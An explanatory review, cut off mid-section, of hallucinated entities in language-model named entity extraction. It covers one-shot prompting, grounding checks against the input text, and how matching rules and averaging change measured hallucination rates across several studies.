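# Hallucinated entities under one-shot prompting, and overgeneralisation as a cause

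## One-shot prompts and the kinds of hallucinated entity

Named entity extraction, also known as named entity recognition, is the task of finding the things a text names and sorting them by type. The usual types are people, organisations and places, but biologists also extract genes and diseases, and security analysts extract hacker groups and software vulnerabilities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work because a user can describe the task in plain words, add a worked example if that helps, and get a list back.

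When a model is asked to list the entities in a text, it sometimes includes hallucinated entities, which the text does not support. One of several competing hypotheses attributes them to overgeneralisation, in which the model takes a pattern from the single worked example in the prompt and applies it to texts where it does not hold.

### Labelling a text and generating a list

Older extraction systems label each word in a sentence as part of a person's name, part of a place name, or not part of a name. They can label words wrongly, but they cannot return a word that is not in the sentence.

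A generative model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token is a likely continuation of the instruction, the input text and the answer so far. Names from the input are usually the most likely continuations, but the model can use any token in its vocabulary at every step. Unless the developer restricts the output, it can therefore include names that are not in the input.

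The output format decides how closely each name stays tied to the text. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, compared five formats on eight open models. In two of them the model rewrites the whole sentence and puts brackets or tags around the names. The other three ask for structured lists: names grouped by type, names numbered by occurrence, or names with their exact character positions. Positions would pin every name to a spot in the text, but models are bad at counting characters. On two standard benchmarks the position format averaged an F1 score of 53.91, against 91.91 for bracketed sentences. (F1 combines the share of returned entities that are right with the share of right entities that the model returns; here the maximum is 100.)

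Lists grouped by type did nearly as well as brackets, at 90.78, and they are easy to load into a database. *Mind Your Steps in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (Shlyk, Montanelli and colleagues, 2026) defines an entity mention as a start position, an end position and a type. But a list grouped by type gives only the type, not the positions, so someone has to go back to the text to check whether each name appears there and, if so, where.

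A model that is free to output names absent from the input sentence will not necessarily do so. Zhan and colleagues sorted errors into eight types, one of which covers such names. In their example, the sentence is about the football club Inter, and the output also lists "Milan". Errors of this type made up 0% of the total when they examined LLaMA3.1-8B on news text. However, that model had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on about 14,000 annotated sentences, far more than the single example in a one-shot prompt.

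### Zero, one or several demonstrations

A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, consisting of an input and the desired output. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out the terms most researchers still use. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has exactly one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments).

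In Brown and colleagues' translation example, the prompt gives the instruction to translate English to French, one completed pair, "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and then the word "cheese" with nothing after it. The model predicts what comes next without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training.

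One-shot prompting is treated as a separate case because people often brief each other by giving one example and then the job. An instruction alone can leave the wanted format unclear, and a single demonstration clears that up with little effort. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* used a prompt of this kind. The demonstration was one record, for the gene ACVR2B, from CHDgene, a database of genes linked to congenital heart disease. The models then had to produce similar records from full scientific papers.

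A demonstration shows more than the format. It also contains specific names, in a certain number and order, and of certain types. A second, different example would give the model some evidence about which of these features matter, but with only one, it has to rely on the instruction and its training. Brown and colleagues listed avoiding spurious correlations among the advantages of giving no demonstrations, and Shlyk and colleagues warn that a few misleading examples can make a model's behaviour unstable or wrong. To address this, Shlyk and colleagues rely on written annotation guidelines, though their prompts still include an example.

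### An example with four outputs

Suppose a prompt asks a model to extract the people, organisations and places from a sentence. Its one demonstration pairs the sentence "Maria Lopez joined Acme in Lisbon" with the output "person Maria Lopez, organisation Acme, place Lisbon". The new input is "Chen resigned from the board on Tuesday", and the model returns Chen, Chen, Acme and Geneva.

| Output | In the input? | In the demonstration? | Kind |
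|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Yes, once | No | Correct |
| Chen | No second mention | No | Over-generated mention |
| Acme | No | Yes | Copied entity |
| Geneva | No | No | Fabricated entity with no source in the prompt |

The correct answer was one name, "Chen". The second "Chen" is an over-generated mention, which means the output lists a real entity more times than the input names it. "Acme" and "Geneva" are fabricated entities because neither name appears in the input. *Lesser the Shots, Higher the Hallucinations* (Kodikara and Verspoor, 2024) makes this distinction in a study of extracting genetic information from biomedical texts. One of the texts mentions the gene PMP22 seven times, and the model listed it 34 more times than that.

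Over-generated mentions do no harm when a user needs each name only once, because the duplicates can be merged. But they make the count badly wrong for a user who counts mentions, perhaps to judge which gene a paper is mainly about. Merging duplicates does not remove fabricated entities.

Copied entities are fabricated entities whose names appear in the demonstration. A separate label is useful because anyone can look for them by comparing the output with the prompt. A match does not prove that the model took the name from the demonstration, though. "Acme", for example, is a stock name for an imaginary company, so a model might have written it without any demonstration.

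### Faithful to the text or true of the world

Even if Chen really did sit on Acme's board and the board meets in Geneva, the output still contains two fabricated entities, because the input sentence mentions neither. "Milan" is a similar case, since Inter is a Milan club. The standard here is faithfulness (support in the input text), not factuality (truth about the world).

Researchers in automatic summarisation developed this distinction, and some of them defend true additions. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) accepts hallucinations that draw on correct background knowledge and improve the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news story that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The machine-written summary calls him European Commission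 President Jean-Claude Juncker, which is correct and helpful but not in the story. They checked 2,838 entities in 800 such summaries. About 15.5% were unsupported by the source but true, and another 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as formulas. Let *R* be the reference text and *c* any claim in the model's answer. A value of 1 means a hallucination:

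$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if, for some } c,\ R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if, for some } c,\ R \models \neg c, \text{ or } c \text{ is specific and untrue}$$

The first formula gives 1 whenever the reference fails to support a claim, whereas the second requires a contradiction or a false specific detail. Let *R* be the sentence about Chen and *c* be the suggestion that the board was Acme's. If *c* is true, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.

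Valjakka and colleagues wrote the formulas to criticise applying the faithfulness standard to open-ended question answering. The reference in that task is a short answer that omits much, so correct elaboration fails the standard. They exempt tasks where the output should come from a given source, and extraction is one of these. The user wants a record of what the document names. Even a true addition makes that record inaccurate, and the user cannot tell it from a guess without checking the document.

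Other classifications put the same error under different headings. The *HAD* hallucination taxonomy (2025) has a "baseless information" category for unsupported content in tasks where the output must keep strictly to the given context. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older split between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source. Fabricated entities are mostly extrinsic, because a name alone in a list rarely contains enough information to contradict the source.

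### Borderline cases

Many outputs fall between a correct name and a fabricated one. The mildest cases differ from the correct name only in spelling, spacing or letter case. Volkanovska, in *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, found that models returned the climate model "WRF-UCM" where the annotated text had "WRF - UCM". In Kodikara and Verspoor's data, "Carcinomas basocelulares" counted as a fabrication because of a capital letter. A human reader would accept both, but a program that compares strings character by character rejects them. Small differences can also cause later steps to fail. *Accurate SPARQL generation via in-context learning and schema-based query construction* reports that a model changed "=" to "=>" while copying a chemical reaction, and the database lookup then failed.

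Extra words around a real name are harder to excuse because they can change which entity is named. Kodikara and Verspoor found "dipeptidyl peptidase IV" in a text and "dipeptidyl peptidase-4 inhibitor" in the output. Most of the characters match, but the first is an enzyme and the second is a type of drug that blocks it.

Placeholders raise the opposite problem, because counting them as hallucinated entities will overstate how often a model makes up names. When asked for a gene and a related disease in the sentence "Thus, the role of SIVA in tumorigenesis remains unclear", the model gave the gene as SIVA and the disease as "NA". The researchers' procedure discarded the answer as a hallucination because "NA" is not in the sentence. But "NA", or "not applicable", is a sensible answer when the text names no disease. In the running example, "NA" would have been a much better entry for the place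 than "Geneva".

Another kind of error is the background mention, an entity that the input names but the task did not ask for. If the model had returned "Tuesday", that would be a background mention, because the word is in the sentence but is not a person, an organisation or a place. Shlyk and colleagues show a model that was asked for chemicals and correctly returned lysophosphatidic acid, but also returned LPA1 and LPA3, which are proteins from the same passage.

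An extracted entity can be wrong even when it is of the right type. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models extract hacker groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on cyberattacks. The models also listed vulnerabilities that a report mentioned but that played no part in the attack it described. Qian thinks the models mistake "mentioned" for "used". Because the names are in the text, these are errors of relevance rather than hallucinations.

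Some apparent errors of this kind come from gaps in the gold annotation. Researchers score output against this list of correct entities, which annotators make, and Qian found that the list for these reports sometimes left out entities relevant to the attack.

### Three candidate causes

Three explanations compete to account for fabricated entities such as "Acme" and "Geneva".

- Overgeneralisation: the model takes from the demonstration a rule such as "every sentence yields a person, an organisation and a place", and applies it to a sentence that names only a person.
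- Copying from the demonstration: the model reproduces a name that it has just processed in the prompt, as may have happened with "Acme".
- Recall from training: the model supplies a name that its training data links to the subject, as "Geneva" might be linked to boards and resignations.

Overgeneralisation can work together with copying or recall. It would explain why the model wrote down an organisation at all, but the name "Acme" would have to come from one of the other two.

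### What a wrong entry does

A reader who has the source at hand in a chat window can spot "Geneva" and ignore it. People who later use a database can't do this, because they see the entry without the sentence it came from. If a model copied a heart defect from the ACVR2B demonstration into another gene's record, that record would look like any other.

Medical coding adds another step where a model can make errors, because the model must attach an identifier from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to each clinical term it finds. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined the terms that most often received nonexistent identifiers. For every model, at least half of those terms were genuine mentions in the text, so a model can find a real term and still give it a made-up identifier.

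In security work, the number of extra entities is a problem. One model in Qian's tests returned an average of 15.1 vulnerability identifiers per report, when the gold annotation had at most two. Analysts often load such output into a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them, where each extra entity can create a link between a hacker group and a flaw it never exploited. Most of these extras were background mentions, so checking whether the name occurs in the report would not remove them.

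That test does catch fabricated names, and some projects include it in their design. In *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) plan to search health records for patients who may have an undiagnosed connective tissue disorder. Their system will discard any extracted phrase that does not occur word for word in the doctor's note.

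## Checking output entities against the input text

A grounding check tests whether an output entity occurs in the input text. The simplest version is a word-for-word search, which Arvan and colleagues plan for doctors' notes. It gives a yes or no for each phrase, which isn't enough to count the different kinds of hallucinated entity. In the running example, the search accepts the second "Chen" and rejects both "Acme" and "Geneva" without showing that one of them is in the demonstration.

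### The check step by step

Kodikara and Verspoor needed to turn a model's list of names into positions in the text. Their program took the names in order and mapped the first listing of a name to its first occurrence, the second listing to the second occurrence, and so on. Any listing left over was a hallucination. With some normalisation beforehand and a search of the demonstration afterwards, the procedure is:

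1. Convert the input text, the demonstration and the output names to lower case, and replace every run of spaces or line breaks with a single space.
2. Take the output mentions in order and search the input text for each one as a whole word or phrase.
3. If the name does not occur in the input, label the mention fabricated.
4. If the name has an unused occurrence, assign the mention to it and label the mention grounded.
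5. If earlier mentions have used up every occurrence, label the mention over-generated.
6. Search the demonstration for each fabricated name. If the name is there, label it copied.

The sentence "Chen resigned from the board on Tuesday" contains "Chen" once, so the first "Chen" in the output matches it and the second is over-generated. "Acme" and "Geneva" are fabricated because neither appears in the sentence. Step 6 checks the demonstration for both and finds only "Acme".

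The details of these steps affect the results. Without the whole-word condition, "chen" would also match the end of "kitchen". Line breaks can have a larger effect. Qian scored how often a report contained the evidence that a model cited for an entity. The score was 0.046 at first, because line breaks in the PDF files had split sentences. Replacing the breaks with spaces raised it to 0.220 in a trial on 30 reports.

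### Source precision and the hallucination rate

The usual formula comes from research on summarisation. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, counted the names in a machine-written summary and calculated the share that also occur in the source document. For extraction, the model's list takes the place of the names in the summary:

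$$\text{source precision} = \frac{\text{output entities found in the input}}{\text{all output entities}}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = 1 - \text{source precision}$$

Seitl, Kovářík and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the quality of information extraction*, use the same ratio to help decide when to stop asking a model for more entities. On one business document, the ratio was 0.56 after the first pass and fell to 0.42 after they asked the model five more times to look for entities it had missed.

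The formula does not settle what counts as one entity or where the program should look for it. As a result, the four names in the running example can produce four different rates:

| Counting rule | Counted as hallucinated | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mention, repeats accepted | Acme, Geneva | 4 | 50% |
| Every mention, surplus repeats rejected | Chen (second), Acme, Geneva | 4 | 75% |
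| Distinct names | Acme, Geneva | 3 | 67% |
| Every mention, with the demonstration searched as well | Geneva | 4 | 25% |

The 75% figure suits a user who counts mentions, and the 67% figure suits one who merges duplicates before loading names into a database. The 25% figure is a mistake, and an easy one to make because the demonstration and the input are in the same prompt. A program that searches the whole prompt finds "Acme" in the demonstration and accepts it, as it would any other entity copied from there. This also makes prompts with more demonstrations look better than they are, since each demonstration adds text that might contain a fabricated name.

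Published scoring code has contained a similar mistake. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, audited the scoring of systems that extract facts from reports on cyberattacks. Several public programs, including their own at first, pooled all the reports before comparing output with gold annotation, so a prediction from one report could count as correct because it matched the annotation of another. On their data, pooling inflated the number of correct predictions by 6.4%.

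The rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a model returns 4 names for one text, 2 of them fabricated, and 16 names for another, none fabricated. Pooling the names gives 2 out of 20, or 10%, while averaging the two texts' rates (50% and 0%) gives 25%. Nan and colleagues report both kinds of average. A text for which the model returns no names has no rate, because the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to say whether they leave such texts out.

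The fabrication rate depends on whether names or pairs are counted, too. Kodikara and Verspoor also extracted gene-disease pairs and discarded any pair with a name missing from the text. If a model returns two pairs with one fabricated name in each, half of the names are fabricated, but both pairs count as fabricated.

### Low precision without hallucination

Most extraction studies report precision, recall and F1 against gold annotation, and not source precision. With *TP* for output entities that are in the gold annotation, *FP* for output entities that are not, and *FN* for gold entities that the model missed, the formulas are:

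$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The gold annotation for the running example is one mention of "Chen". Precision is therefore 1 out of 4 (25%), recall is 100%, and F1 is 40%.

At 25% precision, 75% of the returned entities are false positives. These can be hallucinations, but they can also be background mentions, real names with the wrong type or boundaries, or correct entities that the annotators overlooked. If the model had returned "Chen", "board" and "Tuesday", precision would be 33%, but the hallucination rate would be zero because all three words are in the sentence. One minus precision is an upper limit on the share of fabricated entities, as long as the gold annotation contains only names from the text and both scores use the same matching rule. The true share may be far lower. One of Qian's models had a precision of 6.9% on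 software vulnerabilities, but in a three-level annotation of sampled outputs, very few of the errors were attributed to invention.

Arvan and colleagues define a hallucination as output that does not correspond to the input text or the permitted output format, and a modelling error as a wrong choice within those limits. If a doctor's note reads "no joint hypermobility" and the model records joint hypermobility as present, the record is wrong but passes the grounding check, because the phrase appears word for word in the note. Arvan and colleagues will look for such errors separately, in cases where their system disagrees with experts who have reviewed the patients' charts.

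*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) had a language model and a research assistant each identify the speakers in transcripts of public meetings. Where the model seemed to have the wrong person, the name it gave appeared elsewhere in the transcript 86% of the time. The model had usually given a real speaker's name to the wrong passage, which is a modelling error. In another 85 mismatches, the assistant wrote only a surname and the model gave a full name. In 56 of these, the transcript contained the extra part of the name. In the other 29, the model may have supplied it from training, or the transcript may have spelled it differently.

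Formatting errors are best counted separately from invented names. In Kodikara and Verspoor's Spanish texts, the model sometimes returned character positions instead of a name, such as "0-29" for a brain tumour whose name was at positions 11 to 59. Kodikara and Verspoor counted these answers as fabrications, and the answers are also hallucinations under Arvan and colleagues' definition. But the model has not made up a disease in these cases, so a researcher can learn little about invented names from a high count of them.

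### Where exact matching fails

A grounding check's accuracy depends on how it decides whether two strings are the same name. Converting both strings to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces resolves the smallest differences, but many correct names still fail the check.

Aliases often cause correct entities to be marked as wrong. The hacker group APT41 is also known as Winnti Group, and Qian's scoring program, which compares a model's output with the gold annotation, at first treated the two names as different groups. Once it accepted any known alias, one model's precision on hacker groups rose from 39% to 57%. Searching the input text for each output entity has the same weakness. Five of the reports in Qian's collection are about Gamaredon Group but refer to it only by the codename "Operation Armageddon". If a model answers "Gamaredon Group" for one of these reports, the grounding check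 counts the name as fabricated even though it matches the gold annotation.

Canonical names, the standard names in a catalogue, cause the same problem. Qian's models returned "Spearphishing Link", the catalogue name of an attack technique, where the report described a "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". The models identified the technique correctly, but a program that compares strings cannot distinguish its catalogue name from an invented entity.

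In many languages the form of a name changes with its role in the sentence. A Polish text might use "w Genewie" for "in Geneva". If a model returns the dictionary form, "Genewa", or the translation, "Geneva", an exact search of the text will not find it, even though both answers are correct. A checker for such texts needs a list of translated names and a program that reduces words to their dictionary forms.

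Long strings are more likely than short ones to fail an exact match, because one changed word is enough. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models pick out passages that express emotion, ignores punctuation and capitalisation but otherwise requires an exact match. By that rule, 16.3% of the passages from its worst model were hallucinated. Some of these could be quotations with one word changed, which is a much smaller fault than inventing a passage.

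### The opposite risk

Fuzzy matching accepts names that are similar but not identical. *FRaN-X* (2025), a system that labels the roles entities play in a narrative, has unusually explicit rules for comparing its output with gold annotation. Two names match if one is an acronym of the other, if one contains the other, or if they share at least 67% of their words or 80% of their characters. Between 15% and 25% of its matches depended on rules like these.

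Each of these rules can also let a wrong name through. For example, the vulnerability identifiers "CVE-2024-1234" and "CVE-2024-1235" share 12 of their 13 characters but refer to different flaws. The containment rule would find "Oman" inside "woman" if it were applied to a whole text.

Under the very lenient rule that Nan and colleagues use, a name passes if any part of it, apart from words such as "the", occurs in the source. This lets "Barack Obama" match a text that says only "Obama". It would also let "Oslo University" match a text about Harvard University, because both names contain "University". Nan and colleagues found no wrong matches in ten summaries they checked by hand, but ten is too few to show that such matches are rare.

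The measured rate depends on how much similarity the program demands. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* checked the quotations that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave as evidence for facts it had extracted from climate papers. In this 2026 study, a quotation counted as hallucinated if it was not similar enough to anything in the paper:

| Required similarity | All quotations | Without text explaining tables and figures |
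|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Leaving out the text about tables and figures made a much larger difference than changing the threshold. This is probably because software often garbles tables when converting PDFs to plain text, so the check compared the model's quotation with garbled text.

For extraction, it makes sense to require an exact match for identifiers, where one character changes the meaning, and to allow aliases and small spelling differences for people and organisations. A published rate means little without the matching rule used to calculate it. Hakim and Song scored one fixed set of extracted facts under seven matching rules, and the F1 score ranged from 16 to 70 out of 100. They also tried to reconstruct the matching rules of twelve published systems and benchmarks from the papers, but succeeded for only five.

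### Errors that people accept

A perfect matching rule would not fix incomplete or mistaken gold annotation. Even the best-known benchmark for named entity extraction, a set of news articles called CoNLL-03, has systematic errors. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, released a corrected version of its test set.

Volkanovska examined what the wrong answers consist of when a model scores badly against gold annotation. The outputs came from experiments she had described in *Large Language Models as Annotators of Named Entities* (2025). She ran 7,762 prompts on four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, with 3 to 5 demonstrations in each prompt. The texts were scientific papers on climate change and biodiversity, and average F1 was only 27 to 41 out of 100 in the outputs she analysed. She sorted the wrong answers into four classes:

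| Volkanovska's class | Name in the gold annotation? | Category on the permitted list? |
|---|---|---|
| Source of confusion | Yes | Yes, but the wrong one |
| Possible candidate | No | Yes |
| New category | Yes | No |
| Pure noise | No | No |

The models rarely answered with an invented category. On the biodiversity texts, the two larger models never gave a gold entity a new category, and they produced only 4 invalid categories in the pure noise class. The smaller models produced 6 new categories for gold entities and put 56 other strings into more than 15 invalid categories.

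Many of the candidates look reasonable. "Guinea pig" and "termites" are organisms that the annotators had not marked. They had marked "GCM" (general circulation model) as a climate model in some places but not in others. Other candidates are plainly wrong, such as names of people and organisations given as organisms.

Volkanovska's classes do not measure fabrication, because she compared the answers with the gold annotation rather than the input text. If a model invented "Geneva" and labelled it a location, the answer would be classed as a possible candidate, as "guinea pig" was. Some candidates matched names that annotators had marked in the training set, which also supplied her demonstrations. A few of these could have been copied from the demonstrations, but they could equally be common terms in the field. Step 6 of the grounding check would help to separate the two.

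Volkanovska did not ask human judges to review the answers. She cites a survey by Ashok and Lipton, whose prompt design she had adapted, as evidence that people accept many supposed errors. In *PromptNER* (2023), they randomly chose 20 sentences from each of five subject areas, using only sentences for which GPT-4's list of entities differed from the gold list. Each sentence was shown to three of ten annotators, who saw both lists without knowing which came from the model and judged whether each contained all the named entities and nothing else.

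| Subject area | GPT-4's list judged correct | Gold list judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 60% | 35% |
| Literature | 30% | 80% |
| Music | 65% | 65% |
| AI | 35% | 40% |
| Natural sciences | 30% | 40% |
| All | 44% | 52% |

GPT-4 would have lost marks under an ordinary F1 score on every one of these sentences, yet the annotators accepted its list in 44% of cases and the gold list only slightly more often. When asked which list was better, they chose GPT-4's in 33% of cases. It is unclear how often they preferred the gold list, because the paper's table gives 56% overall while its text gives a maximum of 40% in any area.

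The survey has 100 sentences, all chosen because the lists disagreed, so it does not show how often GPT-4 is right in general. Its questions were also about whether a phrase should count as a named entity, not whether the phrase is in the sentence. The results are a good reason to distrust low precision scores, but not to excuse names that the text does not contain.

### Strings, people and a second model

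A string search takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and leaves a record that anyone can inspect. Its main weakness is that it rejects correct names written differently from the input text. Human checkers handle aliases and paraphrases much better, but they are slow and disagree with one another, so some researchers use a second language model instead.

Hakim and Song compared ten automatic rules with human judgement on 378 items from GRID, a benchmark for extracting facts from reports on cyberattacks. Three reviewers had decided whether each extracted fact matched a reference. The rules, which ranged from exact matching to comparisons of meaning, agreed with the reviewers on 60% to 71% of items. The strictest rule missed 40% of the matches that the reviewers accepted. A language model used as a judge agreed with the reviewers on 86% of items.

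These items were whole facts, such as which group used which tool, so the rules had to match the relation as well as the names. Checking a single name should be easier. Hakim and Song also warn that the judge may not do as well in other settings. They cite a test of eight language-model judges on biomedical relations in which accuracy was below 50%.

Seitl and colleagues found that the best checker depends on the type of entity. They inserted short paragraphs about made-up people, laws and other things into business documents, had a model extract entities, and then looked for the made-up ones in the output. The table shows the share that each method found:

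| Entity type | Identical name | Name anywhere in the output | Language model as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 59% | 88% | 83% |
| Legislation | 64% | 94% | 94% |
| Country | 0% | 77% | 47% |
| Insight | 18% | 19% | 75% |

For people, laws and countries, a plain text search did at least as well as the language model. The language model did far better for "insights", which have no fixed name to search for. However, Seitl and colleagues did not compare these results with human judgements, and they reported the highest score for each entity type. Wrongly accepting some entities would therefore have raised a checker's score.

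A model can also be too strict, especially when checking its own output. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an early prompt that asked a model to check its own list of entities and fix any errors. The model often deleted valid entities or changed correct types, apparently because the prompt had told it to look for mistakes. A later prompt showed examples of wrongly marked entities and told the model to remove an entity only if it was confident.

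Using a second model to check whether a name came from the text carries a further risk, because it may have learned the same facts in training as the first. If it has learned that Inter is a Milan club, it might accept "Milan" as supported by a sentence that never mentions the city. A string search only matches characters, so it makes sense to run it first and send only the names it doesn't find to a person or a second model, to check whether the text refers to the same thing in other words.

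## How often entities are hallucinated and which signals reveal them

In a large study of cyberattack reports, almost all the wrong entities that models returned were names that appeared in the reports. Studies of shorter texts, and of text that models write from memory, found higher rates of invented entities.

### Wrong entities in threat reports

Qian tested three models on 315 reports covering 354 attack campaigns, the same collection that Mezzi and colleagues used in an earlier audit. Each model had to list the hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved. Two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, are the cheapest versions their developers offer. Qian included the third, a flagship model called GPT-6.1-Sol, to check whether greater capability would help. Qian fixed the prompts and the pass marks before running the tests.

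The models found most of the entities they should have, along with a great many others. On the 93 reports reserved for testing, the two cheaper models scored as follows:

| Entity type | DeepSeek precision | DeepSeek recall | GLM precision | GLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker groups | 33.6% | 95.7% | 28.4% | 97.8% |
| Vulnerabilities | 6.2% | 85.5% | 6.9% | 88.4% |
| Attack techniques | 29.7% | 80.6% | 17.4% | 80.6% |

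GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 5.7%. Precision is low partly because the gold annotation lists only the main entities of each campaign, while the scoring program counts every mention that a model returns.

To find out what the extra entities were, Qian sampled 360 outputs, 60 for each combination of cheaper model and entity type. Qian used two language models from other developers to check whether each name appears in the report, whether it belongs to the attack described, and whether the extracting model linked it to that attack correctly. A third model was used to settle clear disagreements. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the first two models (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.68, or 0.79 without borderline cases.

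The sample included every output that an automatic search had failed to find in its report, so it contained far more unsupported names than a random sample would. Qian used weights to correct for this:

| Annotators' finding | Outputs in sample | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 134 | 65.6% |
| Relevant, but missing from the gold annotation | 120 | 19.9% |
| Correct | 52 | 10.0% |
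| In the gold annotation, but not relevant | 11 | 2.7% |
| No support in the report | 37 | 1.2% |
| Borderline, or wrongly linked to the attack | 6 | 0.6% |

Qian describes these as shares of all false positives, but they add up to 100% only if they include the 12.7% of outputs that match the gold annotation. Excluding those matches, about 75% of the errors are background mentions, 23% are gaps in the gold annotation and 1.4% are unsupported names, which are rare by either calculation.

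Changes to the prompt had effects that fit this diagnosis. When Qian told the models to list only the main entities, the average F1 per report for hacker groups rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM. It barely helped with vulnerabilities. Limiting DeepSeek to three entities raised its precision on vulnerabilities from 6% to 38% because it returned fewer extras, but it didn't get better at picking the right ones, and its average F1 stayed almost the same.

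The 1.2% figure is a lower bound, because the automatic search was deliberately lenient and may have accepted some invented names that resembled something in the report. The unsupported share ranged from 0.2% to 11.2% across entity types. For vulnerability identifiers, the search found at least 99.7% of the false positives in the text. These identifiers made up so much of the output that they probably pulled the overall figure towards the low end of the range.

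The annotators were language models, which may share blind spots with the models they judged, and no human had yet checked a sample of their work. All the reports also come from one field. On 30 newer reports, background mentions were again the largest group of errors (51.2%), though the annotators agreed less often. The paper does not state how many demonstrations its prompts included, so the 1.2% cannot be taken as the rate for one-shot prompting.

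A low hallucination rate in long reports does not rule out overgeneralisation either. Suppose a model has learned the rule that every text yields a vulnerability. A long threat report contains many vulnerabilities, so the model can follow the rule by listing ones that were mentioned only as background and played no part in the attack. Given a single sentence with no vulnerability in it, the model would have to fabricate one to follow the rule.

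### Short texts and missing information

Rates were higher in a test on short financial texts. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings. They then counted how many of the returned names were absent from the input:

| Model size | Company filings | Financial news | Tweets |
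|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.6% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% |

These models are tiny by current standards. Zhan and colleagues found no such errors in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 14 times as many sentences, so the rates probably overstate the problem for larger models.

*The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) tested two LLaMA-2 models on passages from court judgments that did not contain the requested entities, a case where overgeneralisation should be easiest to see. The 7-billion-parameter model did very poorly, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model lost much less accuracy. The test shows that a model may give an answer when it should return nothing, but it does not show where that answer comes from.

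Models also often invent outputs when the required output is not in the text. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, GPT-5.2 and two Claude models assigned SNOMED CT codes to terms in hospital discharge summaries. Between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes did not exist. Telling the models which terms to code did not lower the rate. But when the researchers supplied five candidate codes for each term, GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes and each Claude model produced one. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, but it is easy to check whether a code exists in the catalogue.

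### Biographies written from memory

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, studied text written without a source. Their dataset, HalluEntity, consists of 157 short biographies by ChatGPT. An earlier project, FActScore, had broken these into simple facts and checked each one against the person's Wikipedia page. GPT-4o then matched the facts to the words that expressed them, and the researchers corrected its labels by hand.

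For example, one biography states that a man was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. The date is correct but the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as hallucinated.

Of the 18,785 entities in the dataset, 15% were hallucinated. However, "entity" here means any meaningful unit of text, including words such as "he" and "on", which Yeh and colleagues always labelled as correct. When they counted words by type, the rate for named entities was often above 30%, and was lowest for people's names, at 13.4%. They attribute the low rate for people's names to the prompts, each of which asked for a biography of a named person. If they are right, a model is less likely to hallucinate a name when the prompt supplies it, even without a source text.

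The 15% in HalluEntity and the 1.2% in Qian's reports are not comparable. HalluEntity measures factuality against Wikipedia, while Qian measured faithfulness to a report. The 15% is also a share of all words and phrases, many of which could not be hallucinated, whereas the 1.2% is a share of extracted groups, vulnerabilities and techniques. The models are also years apart. Researchers would need to run one model with and without a source text, and count the names the same way, to measure how much the text helps.

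### Token probability

A string search finds names that are missing from the input, but it accepts background mentions and rejects some aliases. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that an entity is wrong, beginning with the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it writes.

Two basic scores measure the uncertainty *u* of token *x<sub>i</sub>*, given the text before it:

$$u_i^{\text{likelihood}} = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \qquad u_i^{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

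The likelihood score is high when the model chose an improbable token. The entropy score sums over every token in the vocabulary and is high when many tokens were plausible. Yeh and colleagues averaged these scores over the tokens of each entity. They also tested three scores that take more account of meaning and context.

Claim-conditioned probability considers the ten most probable candidates for a position. Let *E* be the candidates that agree in meaning with the chosen token and *C* those that contradict it:

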